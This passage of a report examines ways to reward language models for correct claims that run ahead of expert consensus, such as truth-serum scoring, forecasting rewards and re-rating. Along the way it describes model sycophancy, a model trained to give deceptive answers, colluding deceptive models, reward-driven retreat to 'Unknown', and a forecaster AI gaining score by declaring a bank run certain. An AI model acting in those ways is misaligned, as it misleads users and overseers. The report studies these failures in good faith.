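If the virus is airborne, 30 per cent of raters accept the claim and the average prediction is 15 per cent. Raters who accept it receive an information score of ln(0.30/0.15), about 0.69, and those who reject it receive ln(0.70/0.85), about −0.19. (Prelec's formula uses the geometric mean of the predictions, which raises 0.69 to 0.72 here.) Raters who accept the claim also predict the vote better, scoring −0.03 against −0.10 for those who reject it.

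Under the example's assumptions, raters should expect a lower score if they accept claims they don't believe, even though uncommon answers can score well. The table gives the information score each rater should expect before the votes come in.

| | Expects for accepting the claim | Expects for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who found persuasive evidence | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| Rater who found none | −0.24 | 0.01 |

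A rater with no persuasive evidence thinks the claim is probably false. If it is false, only 8 per cent of raters will accept it, fewer than predicted, and accepting it will earn about −0.50. Both kinds of rater therefore do best by saying what they think. Paying raters by the serum, instead of by how often they agree with each other, would remove one reason to follow the consensus. A rater who believed the airborne claim would gain by accepting it, even if they expected most others to reject it.

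The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. People must start with the same beliefs about how evidence spreads, each must receive an independent piece of evidence, and the crowd must be large. Even then, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning it earns the highest reward when everyone else is honest. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that people would earn just as much if they all answered every yes-or-no question with the opposite of what they believed.

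### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same comparison to choose an answer. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. They asked, for example, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, and those who said no expected to be in the minority. "Yes" won the vote but got fewer votes than people predicted, so the rule selected "no".

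Asking people how sure they were would not have been enough, because both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even when everyone reasons perfectly. They construct two questions on which two-thirds of people vote yes with 67 per cent confidence and the rest vote no with 83 per cent confidence. The correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other. The responses differ only in that people predict more yes votes on one question than on the other. The comparisons that developers collect for RLHF usually don't include such predictions.

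The researchers tested the rule on 490 items. People answered questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. On items where the researchers also measured confidence, it made 24.2 per cent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The improvement was 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a fairly even split, which left the rule few chances to overturn the majority.

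The artworks come closest to a claim ahead of consensus. Few works sell for more than $30,000, so people who don't recognise a picture sensibly guess low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each voter had allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so majority voting counted that fact many times. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by requiring only about 25 per cent of the votes for a high price, instead of 50. If raters all took their prior from WHO, it would be counted repeatedly in the same way.

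The researchers could look up the answer to every item in these tests, so applying the results to claims whose evidence has not yet come in is an inference. Prelec and colleagues say the rule selects the answer best supported by what respondents know, and that this answer may turn out to be false. They suggest making this explicit by asking what is more likely "given current evidence", which is close to the evidence standard for a truthful answer.

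A developer could use the information scores as a reward. In the example, the airborne claim would score 0.89 higher than its denial. With ordinary comparisons that split 70 to 30 against the claim, it would score 0.85 lower. Suppose the chatbot makes the claim in 30 per cent of its answers before training. By the formula for RLHF at strength 1, training on approval would reduce that to 15.5 per cent, while training on the information score would raise it to 51 per cent. At strength 5, training on the information score would raise it to 97 per cent. Because the score measures how surprising the vote was rather than how probable the claim is, strong optimisation could lead the chatbot to flatly assert a claim that has only even odds of being true.

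### How the rule fails

The rule cannot reveal evidence that no rater has. If all the raters had read only WHO's fact check, the same share would have accepted the airborne claim whether or not it was true. If that share was 8 per cent and everyone predicted 8 per cent, chance would determine whether the rule rewarded the claim, because the share among 100 raters typically varies by almost 3 points. A few specialists knew the evidence for airborne spread in March 2020, but a developer who recruited ordinary crowd workers might not have reached any of them.

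Raters also have to predict each other's answers reasonably well. A rater who had often seen the airborne claim on social media might have guessed that 40 per cent of people would accept it. If most raters guessed this but only 30 per cent accepted the claim, the rule would have rejected a true claim because raters overestimated its popularity.

An organised minority can cause the opposite error. If one rater in ten in 1989 had belonged to a circle of enthusiasts who had convinced one another that cold fusion was real, and raters had predicted on average that 3 per cent would believe in cold fusion, the rule would have chosen it. Its information score would have been ln(0.10/0.03), or 1.20, which is higher than the score for airborne spread. The calculation assumes that people know roughly how many would believe a false claim, but they do not when a movement grows unnoticed.

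The enthusiasts could also cheat. Suppose everyone else correctly predicted that 10 per cent would accept cold fusion, while the enthusiasts all predicted zero. The average prediction would fall to 9 per cent, below the actual share, and cold fusion would win. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues recommend paying people according to their Bayesian truth serum scores, because a false prediction lowers the score of whoever makes it. Payment may not deter people who care more about getting a chatbot to endorse their theory than about the money.

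### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring is another way to reward judgements that nobody can check, such as how many lives a policy would save. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into separate teams and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question carefully, they can best match its forecast by working out the truth.

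The researchers tested the idea on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast figures such as vaccinations, temperatures and oil prices for the end of the month. One group could win prizes for matching the outcomes, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. On the main measure, the two prize groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, rewarding people for matching the outcomes worked slightly better than rewarding them for matching the panel (p = 0.03).

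Most of the information behind such forecasts was public, but someone who is right early may have evidence that the other team lacks, or may take the shared evidence more seriously. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who has read an untranslated article in an uncommon language and has a financial reason to ignore it if she thinks the other team will miss it. A forecaster in March 2020 might have put the chance of airborne spread at 50 per cent while expecting the other team's median to be 5 per cent. If that expectation was correct, reporting 50 per cent would have produced a squared error of about 0.20, and reporting 5 per cent would have produced none. Reciprocal scoring has better judges than most approval rewards, but it still penalises an early claim whenever the evidence for it fails to persuade the other team before scoring.

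Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the team will miss it only 0.5 per cent of the time. But people who rely on the same official pages do not search independently, and whoever finds the article still has to convince teammates. The serum avoids part of the problem by asking raters both what they believe and what they expect others to believe. A rater can accept the airborne claim, predict that few others will, and earn a good score for both answers.

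In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range forecasts like those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasters would often get no feedback on these questions otherwise, so some pressure to conform may be acceptable if it leads to more careful work.

Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed self-resolving prediction markets in 2023. An ordinary prediction market pays traders once the event they bet on is decided. In a self-resolving market, forecasters state probabilities one after another, each seeing all the earlier ones. After each forecast the market has some chance of closing, and when it closes, the last forecast is used in place of the outcome. The market pays all but the final few forecasters according to how close they came to that last forecast, which should be the best available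 substitute for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the most information.

Such a market could reward someone who was right early if later forecasters were persuaded before it closed. Suppose it pays traders for moving the forecast closer to the final one, measured on a logarithmic scale, and a trader moves the probability of airborne spread from 5 to 50 per cent. If the market closes at 40 per cent, the trader gains 0.54. If later traders trust WHO and return the probability to 5 per cent, the trader loses 0.49. The market must stay open long enough for others to examine the evidence, but it need not stay open until the evidence is conclusive.

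### A crowd made of one model

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian Truth Serum to train language models to be less sycophantic. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions and paired each with a statement of the user's opinion. During training, the model answered each question 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would say "true". The researchers treated the 64 answers as a crowd and scored each one using the other answers and predictions. The training algorithm then made the higher-scoring answers more likely, without using the correct answers.

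The main test compared the answers of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with and without the user's opinion in the question. Before training, adding the opinion changed the model's answer on 23 per cent of the questions. After training, it did so on 4 per cent. The model's accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80 to 93 per cent, while its accuracy without the opinion fell by 2 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers directly reduced the changes in answers by about the same amount.

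These figures come from one training run and 100 test questions. Of four other small models, only Phi-3 showed a clear improvement on the same test, although all five models held their positions longer in conversations with repeated pressure. The method also used about 80 times as much computation as the two simpler methods that trained on correct answers. One of those simpler methods reduced flips to 1 per cent.

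It is not clear why the serum worked. When the researchers rewarded only the information score, SmolLM3-3B ended up giving the same answer to everything. When they rewarded only the prediction score, flips fell by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full serum. Their theory cannot explain this, because the prediction score does not depend on which answer the model gives. They also tried the peer truth serum, a simpler method that asks for no predictions. It rewards an answer for matching another answer from the group, and rewards it more if that answer has been rare. This reduced flips by 15 points. Two related methods without a bonus for rare answers did not clearly help, so the researchers suspect that the bonus matters. However, those methods also gave noisier rewards.

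For claims ahead of consensus, the main limitation is that all 64 answers come from the same model with the same training, so none is based on evidence that the others lack. The answers differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. If the model leans towards "true" but says "false" to please the user, the serum can bring its answers back into line with its belief, but it cannot correct a wrong belief. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's beliefs were wrong, "the same reward would preserve the error".

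Suppose a chatbot in March 2020 had learned from its training text that COVID-19 was not airborne, but agreed with users who suspected it was. Serum training would have made it stand by the WHO's position. If the chatbot had instead believed that airborne spread was likely but learned from raters not to mention it, serum training might have led it to state that early claim. Approval training seemed to open a similar gap between what Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant believed and what it said.

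### Scoring answers by what they reveal about others

Qiu and colleagues used a different form of peer prediction, which also works on long answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer a question and ask another model, called the expert, to predict one answer after reading another. The score for the answer it read is

ln(probability of the other answer after reading) − ln(probability before reading).

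An answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69, if reading it doubles the probability that the expert gives to another answer. An informative answer should score well, because someone who understands a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

To test this as a training reward, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the expert used in scoring had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well. The same training had little effect on an ordinary model that had not learned to deceive.

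The test questions came from subjects such as mathematics, science and law, and had known answers. An early claim is a harder case, because most of the other answers may be wrong in the same way. If nearly every model wrote that COVID-19 was not airborne, an answer that only said the opposite might not help the expert predict the other answers. An answer that explained why WHO rejected airborne spread, and why the evidence for that position was weaker than it looked, might help more. Qiu and colleagues also note that their theory covers a single deceptive participant but not several that collude. Models trained on the same text could have a similar effect without colluding, by repeating the same mistake.

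### When the models share their mistakes

Developers can query language models cheaply and as often as they like, which makes the models appealing as a crowd. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Naman Goel, which found that a model's "surprisingly likely" answers were more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Later results for crowds of models are less encouraging.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried five ways of combining answers, including the surprisingly popular rule. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions 25 times each, and also asked what percentage of language models would say yes. None of the methods consistently beat a single answer. On 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended, every method did about as well as guessing. Those questions most resemble claims ahead of consensus,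 because the models could not have learned the answers.

The surprisingly popular rule did worst on 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Applied to one model at a time, it was right on 8 to 29 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. An appendix to the paper says the rule brought large gains on this test, but these figures contradict that. The exam's makers had kept questions that leading models got wrong, which helps explain scores below chance. The result still shows that the models contained no informed minority for the rule to find.

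Denisov-Blanch and colleagues trace the failure to shared errors. On 53 per cent of the mathematics problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. Their choices also matched more often than chance when they were asked to pick A, B, C or D after a string of random characters, even though no answer was correct. The models were much better at predicting each other's answers than at identifying which answers were true. A developer could therefore treat a predicted consensus as a reason to search for evidence, but not as proof.

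Letting models discuss a question may not help either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that discussion led some groups of small models to agree confidently on false claims.

Agreement between models is more useful when they make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement across different models was better than trained verifiers at picking out correct solutions to reasoning problems. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so models that reach the same result independently are often right. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and in March 2020 most of the available text would have led every model to it.

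Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest training models on separate data or giving them outside evidence. A simple version would use AI judges with different knowledge cutoffs. Suppose that in January 2022 only one of five judges had training data recent enough to include WHO's change of position, and that the judges on average predicted 10 per cent support for airborne spread. Actual support would be 20 per cent, making the claim surprisingly popular, so the newest judge's answer would be chosen over the outdated answer of the other four. In March 2020, there was no such announcement to include in the training data, so the newest judge could have helped only if it had weighed the early evidence differently from the rest.

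## Rewarding forecasts once the outcome is known

The surprisingly popular rule and similar methods score a claim without anyone finding out whether it is true. A developer who can wait can instead ask the model for a probability and score it once the outcome is known. This is called a resolution-based reward, and it depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so a rater's opinion of the answer cannot affect it.

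### Why justified dissent pays

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters who report the probability they actually believe get an expected score at least as good as any other forecast would give them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a rule strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

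The logarithmic score, or log score, is strictly proper. It equals ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the stated probability. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. A forecaster who believes that the chance is q expects

q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest at the honest answer, p = q. The Brier score is also strictly proper.

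Suppose the consensus gives a claim a 10 per cent chance and a model gives it 60 per cent.

| | Log score if the claim is true | Log score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus: 10% | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| Model: 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| Model's advantage | +1.79 | −0.81 |

If q is the true chance, the model's expected advantage is 1.79q − 0.81(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is above about 31 per cent. Under the Brier score the threshold is 35 per cent, halfway between the two forecasts. The model can therefore beat the consensus on average even when the claim is more likely false than true. For example, if the true chance is 40 per cent, the model's forecast of 60 per cent is too high but still scores better on average. A rater who believed the consensus and applied the same formula before the outcome was known would expect the model to score 0.55 lower than the consensus.

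Disagreeing with the consensus for its own sake lowers a model's score. Suppose the consensus gives each of 1,000 claims a 10 per cent chance, and 100 of them prove true. A model that assigns 60 per cent to every claim gains 1.79 points on each of the 100 true claims and loses 0.81 on each of the 900 false ones, so it finishes about 551 points behind the consensus. A second model uses evidence to select 100 of the claims, of which 60 prove true. It assigns 60 per cent to those 100 and matches the consensus on the rest. It finishes 75 points ahead, even though 40 of the claims it selected were false and the consensus was perfectly calibrated over the whole set.

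The log score also penalises overstating a justified dissent. A model that assigns a claim a 60 per cent probability has an expected log score of −0.67 if it reports that probability, −1.42 if it reports 10 per cent to match the consensus, and −1.85 if it reports 99 per cent. The log score therefore discourages stating flatly that "COVID-19 spreads through the air" on middling evidence even more than it discourages repeating the consensus.

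### Training on old news

Waiting for events would make training very slow. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoid the wait by using events that have already happened and hiding the outcomes from the model. Their method has five steps:

1. Freeze a collection of English-language news articles at some past date.
2. Use those articles to write a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled after that date.
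3. Have a separate language model, the resolver, read later news and record whether the event happened. The resolver never sees the forecasts, and training does not change it.
4. Give the model being trained the question and articles from before the date. It reasons and states a probability, and does so four times.
5. Score each forecast with the log score, subtract the average of the four, and make the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely.

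The table works through the last step for four invented forecasts. A positive number means that training makes the forecast more likely.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | On average, if the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.24 | +0.64 | −0.49 |
| 30% | −0.14 | +0.39 | +0.07 |
| 60% | +0.55 | −0.17 | +0.26 |
| 80% | +0.84 | −0.86 | +0.16 |

On any single event, the forecast that was most extreme in the right direction earns the highest reward. If events of some kind happen 60 per cent of the time, a forecast of 60 per cent scores best only over many of them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

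Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025. They tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts news events. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, with the forecasts sorted into ten bands. Lower is better in both columns.

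| Model, on Metaculus questions | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B before training, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

On 500 test questions made the same way as the training set, the model's Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198. Always answering 50 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the model began with almost no measurable skill on these questions. All four researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose software generates this kind of training data, so they have an interest in the result.

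The company and two outside academics later compared different scoring rules as rewards. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions under five strictly proper rules. All five improved the model's Brier score, from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. Training on the log score produced the lowest calibration error, and training on the Brier score produced the best Brier score, though the main comparison used only one training run per rule. About 28 per cent of the test events happened, so a forecaster who gave that figure every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204.

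The same paper leaves out the KL penalty because, with it, the best policy trades accuracy against staying close to the old model, and stating the real probability may no longer earn the most reward. The KL penalty, a safeguard against raters' shared mistakes, can therefore interfere with honest forecasts.

### Forecasts without a list of options

Someone ahead of consensus often has to think of a claim as well as judge it, but a yes-or-no question supplies the claim. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and other centres in Tübingen, studied this harder task independently of Lightning Rod Labs. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, they generated 52,183 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The model had to name an answer and give the probability that it was right.

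Chandak and colleagues scored a correct answer 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², where q is the stated probability. A model that has a chance p of being right and states q = p scores p² on average, so a 5 per cent guess earns an average of only 0.0025 points. Models trained on this score alone learned to stop attempting hard questions and answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore added one point for every correct answer, which raises the average for the same guess to about 0.05 points. The extra point does not depend on q, so the model still scores best by stating its real confidence. "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent of answers, and accuracy rose.

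This result is useful because an unlikely answer can't be ahead of consensus if the model never mentions it. The training method also differs from only rewarding bold claims that come true, because the model still loses points for overstating its confidence. On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained 8-billion-parameter model gave probabilities that scored better than those of GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times larger.

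### Matching the best humans is not the same as beating the consensus

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute had already acknowledged the same weakness.

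Live tournaments avoid that problem. On Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI systems trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In a separate Metaculus contest open to all, an AI system was in first place on 20 August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems.

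Forecasters can do well by following the consensus closely. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms, and entrants see the platform's current price or crowd forecast, which serves as a consensus probability. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared 527 entries with these prices. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was demonstrably better. The comparison slightly disadvantages entrants, because it uses a price ten days newer than the one they saw. But ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and would have scored 70.9 by copying it. Always answering 50 per cent scores 50.

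The two entries that came closest to beating the market were the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI, so beating it is hard for people as well as machines. Dominus also found that the average entry did best against the market where the market was least certain. Claims ahead of consensus are the opposite case, because the market is confident and wrong. A reward based on outcomes would be high for a model that spotted such claims, but these results give little sign that current systems can do so often.

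### Claims that take years, or never settle

The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* cover periods of days to several weeks, and those in the comparison of scoring rules cover 7 to 90 days. Live tournaments are also short. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 AI systems on events that all resolved between January and May. These periods are all much shorter than the almost 21 months WHO took to accept airborne transmission.

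Using past events does not remove this limit, because the model must not already know the outcome. The longest usable horizon is therefore roughly the time since the model's training data ended. To train on five-year forecasts, a developer would have to use a model whose training data ended five years ago or wait five years for the outcomes. Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy fell month by month between May and August 2025, which suggests that skill over a few weeks does not reliably predict skill over years. For longer horizons, they could only check whether forecasts for events up to 2028 were consistent with one another. A table in the paper shows that inconsistencies fell by 15 per cent on one measure and 4 per cent on another after training, although the main text gives larger figures.

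A short horizon can also reward a model for predicting what an institution will say rather than for judging whether a claim is true. Suppose a developer had turned the dispute over COVID-19 into the question "Will WHO say by 26 June 2020 that the virus spreads through the air?" The answer was no, because WHO did not begin to change its position until July. A model with accurate information about both the virus and the agency should have given a low probability and would have scored well, but the score would not have measured whether it was right about how the virus spreads.

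A question about how the virus spreads would have been hard to settle by any date in 2020 because people disagreed about the word "airborne". Turtel and colleagues discard questions that the resolver cannot settle with high confidence. Chandak and colleagues kept 7 per cent of about 745,000 candidate questions. Nearly 45 per cent of the answers to the questions they kept are people's names, and 20 per cent are places. A developer could get closer to the science by asking about observations, such as whether a laboratory would grow live virus from hospital air by the end of the year. For claims with no such test, the remaining option is for people to judge them again later.

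When a claim does resolve, scoring repeated forecasts can reward forecasters who reach the right answer early. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents on the sum of their scores over several dates. If the claim is true, an agent that raises its forecast from 10 to 60 per cent in March scores 1.79 points more than a slower agent on every scoring date until the slower agent makes the same change.

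### When the future leaks into the past

Training a model to forecast from old news works only if the model cannot see what happened next. *AlphaBet* proves that its reward favours honest forecasts, but the proof assumes that the dated articles do not reveal any outcomes. If they do, the model gets the highest reward by finding the answer there, without weighing evidence.

Limiting a search engine to old pages does not reliably keep out later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages from before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41 per cent, a page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 per cent. An AI judge assessed the pages and agreed well with human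 checkers on a sample.

On 93 questions, GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.242 when it saw only clean pages, about the same as with no pages. Its score improved to 0.108 with pages that leaked strong hints or the answer. A developer who didn't know about the leak would have mistaken the improvement for a large gain in forecasting skill.

Many of the leaks came from pages whose owners had updated them. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. One old article appeared beside a box of related stories that mentioned a later launch. Omissions can also reveal an outcome. A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that none had happened by then. WHO's question-and-answer page on COVID-19 would also leak the outcome, because the agency later revised it to include airborne transmission.

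Leaks from search ranking are harder to remove. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page were that old, the selection would still hint at what was coming.

Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of search engines. Even then, more than 40 per cent of the questions selected for training contained the answer. Training on the questions without removing these answers made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

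The model may also have already read about some of the events it forecast. Turtel and colleagues say that their training events came after Qwen3's knowledge ended, but Alibaba has published no cutoff for Qwen3. It released the model in April 2025, and the test forecasts begin on 1 February 2025. Remembering the events would also have helped the untrained version, though training might have taught the model to make better use of what it remembered.

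### Faulty outcomes and convenient questions

Resolvers make mistakes, and Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5 per cent for one automated system. Suppose a resolver gets 5 per cent of outcomes wrong at random. Events with a true chance of 60 per cent will be recorded as happening 59 per cent of the time, which hardly matters. But events with a true chance of 1 per cent will be recorded as happening 5.9 per cent of the time, and a model trained on these outcomes will learn to forecast about 6 per cent.

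Errors that follow the consensus would do more damage. A resolver reading the news in June 2020 would probably have marked "COVID-19 spreads through the air" as false, and the model would have lost reward for the early claim, just as it would have with human raters. *Future-as-Label* used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its resolver. In Sun and colleagues' test, that model usually kept its initial mistakes about new claims even when shown correct evidence. Questions such as whether an election took place are much easier to resolve, which is another reason developers prefer them.

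Thousands of questions may also depend on a handful of events. Suppose 100 questions about 2025 all depend on one election with even odds. An honest forecaster says 50 per cent on each and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who picks a winner and says 95 or 5 per cent scores 0.0025 or 0.9025, depending on the result. The gambler's average is much worse, but a developer who tests gamblers on both sides and keeps the best performer will always keep a gambler. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. All 5,120 training forecasts in *Future-as-Label* date from seven months that included a US presidential election, so they provide fewer than 5,120 independent examples.

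The way developers choose questions can also give away the answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could not yet have resolved as yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10 per cent of the questions in one published dataset were trivial for this reason. Questions written from later news can also hint that the answer is yes, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. For example, nobody would have thought to ask in advance whether police would find a body in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street.

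To avoid giving hints, developers should include only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. This makes the test fairer but excludes the slow scientific disputes in which the consensus is most likely to stay wrong for a long time.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that a forecast does not affect what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. If a chatbot has millions of users, its forecasts may affect what they predict.

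Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, so the forecast changes the risk. Their formula for readers' reactions gives the results below. The expected Brier score is this report's addition.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
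|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all honest, because each is accurate once readers have reacted to it. But the AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, which overstates the risk and does the most harm. Publishing that forecast makes a run nearly certain, and a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one.

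Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some such cases. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that keep the error as small as they like if there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. These rules attach enormously higher stakes to some probabilities than to others, so a model trained on them might forecast badly where the stakes were low. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

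A chatbot's forecasts can affect the number of infections in schools, though not the physics of airborne spread. A forecast of high risk might persuade head teachers to open the windows and so prevent the outbreak it predicted. Forecasts could also affect when WHO changes its position, if its officials read them.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the incentive disappears if developers treat the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast, then observe how the world responds and repeat the process. Training on past events meets the first condition, since no forecast made in training can change what happened in 2024. The problem would return if developers rewarded models for forecasts that people were reading and acting on. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring training on feedback from deployed models, but they did not test it in *Future-as-Label*.

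### From forecasts to ordinary answers

Few users ask a chatbot how likely a future event is. Training on forecasts would help with a question such as "How does this virus spread?" only if the habit of weighing evidence carried over to questions about existing facts.

Chandak and colleagues ran the most direct test. After training their model only on forecasts, they measured its calibration on three standard benchmarks: SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test scientific and general reasoning. Calibration improved on all three. A model that knows which of its facts are shaky can say so, and they suggest having it answer "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10 per cent. (That rule would also silence an early claim to which the model gave a 9 per cent chance.)

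In a comparison in the same paper, with 20,000 training questions in each case, training on yes-or-no forecasts hardly improved open-ended ones, and training on open-ended forecasts did not improve yes-or-no ones. If the skill does not transfer easily between two kinds of forecast, it may not transfer to the prose of an ordinary reply, where nobody has asked for a number.

A developer can also train calibration directly on factual questions with known answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for a correct answer with a proper scoring rule for the model's stated confidence. With this method, the developer doesn't need to wait for an outcome or have a resolver judge it. But an answer key from March 2020 would have trained the model to be confident that COVID-19 was not airborne. Forecasts avoid this problem because the outcome arrives after the consensus has formed.

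The benchmarks that Chandak and colleagues used also have settled answers. The results show that training on forecasting can make a model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, but not that it helps a model identify when most experts are wrong. No known study has tested a model trained on outcomes on factual claims that contradicted the consensus and were later confirmed.

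## Asking people to judge again after the evidence arrives

Many claims never turn into an event that someone can record as a yes or a no. No single day's news proved that COVID-19 spreads through the air. People could still judge the claim far better in December 2021 than in March 2020, and a developer could use that later judgement in three ways:

- wait for the evidence, then have people rate the old answers again;
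- show raters a simulated future before they rate;
- train a model to predict what people would conclude with more time or evidence.

All three still base the reward on someone's opinion of the answer rather than on an outcome, though that opinion will hopefully be better informed.

### Waiting and rating again

To re-rate answers, a developer stores the question, the competing answers and the date, and shows them to new raters months or years later. In the earlier example, training at strength 2 on ratings from March 2020 cut the airborne claim from 30 to 5.5 per cent of the chatbot's answers. If 90 per cent of raters in January 2022 preferred the airborne answer, the same training on their choices would raise the claim's share from 30 to 97 per cent.

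A model trained in 2022 would learn from ordinary text how COVID-19 spreads, even without re-rating. Re-rating is worth doing only if it also teaches the model something it can use on questions that are still open, such as how much weight to give an official denial. No known study has tried re-rating with a chatbot's factual answers.

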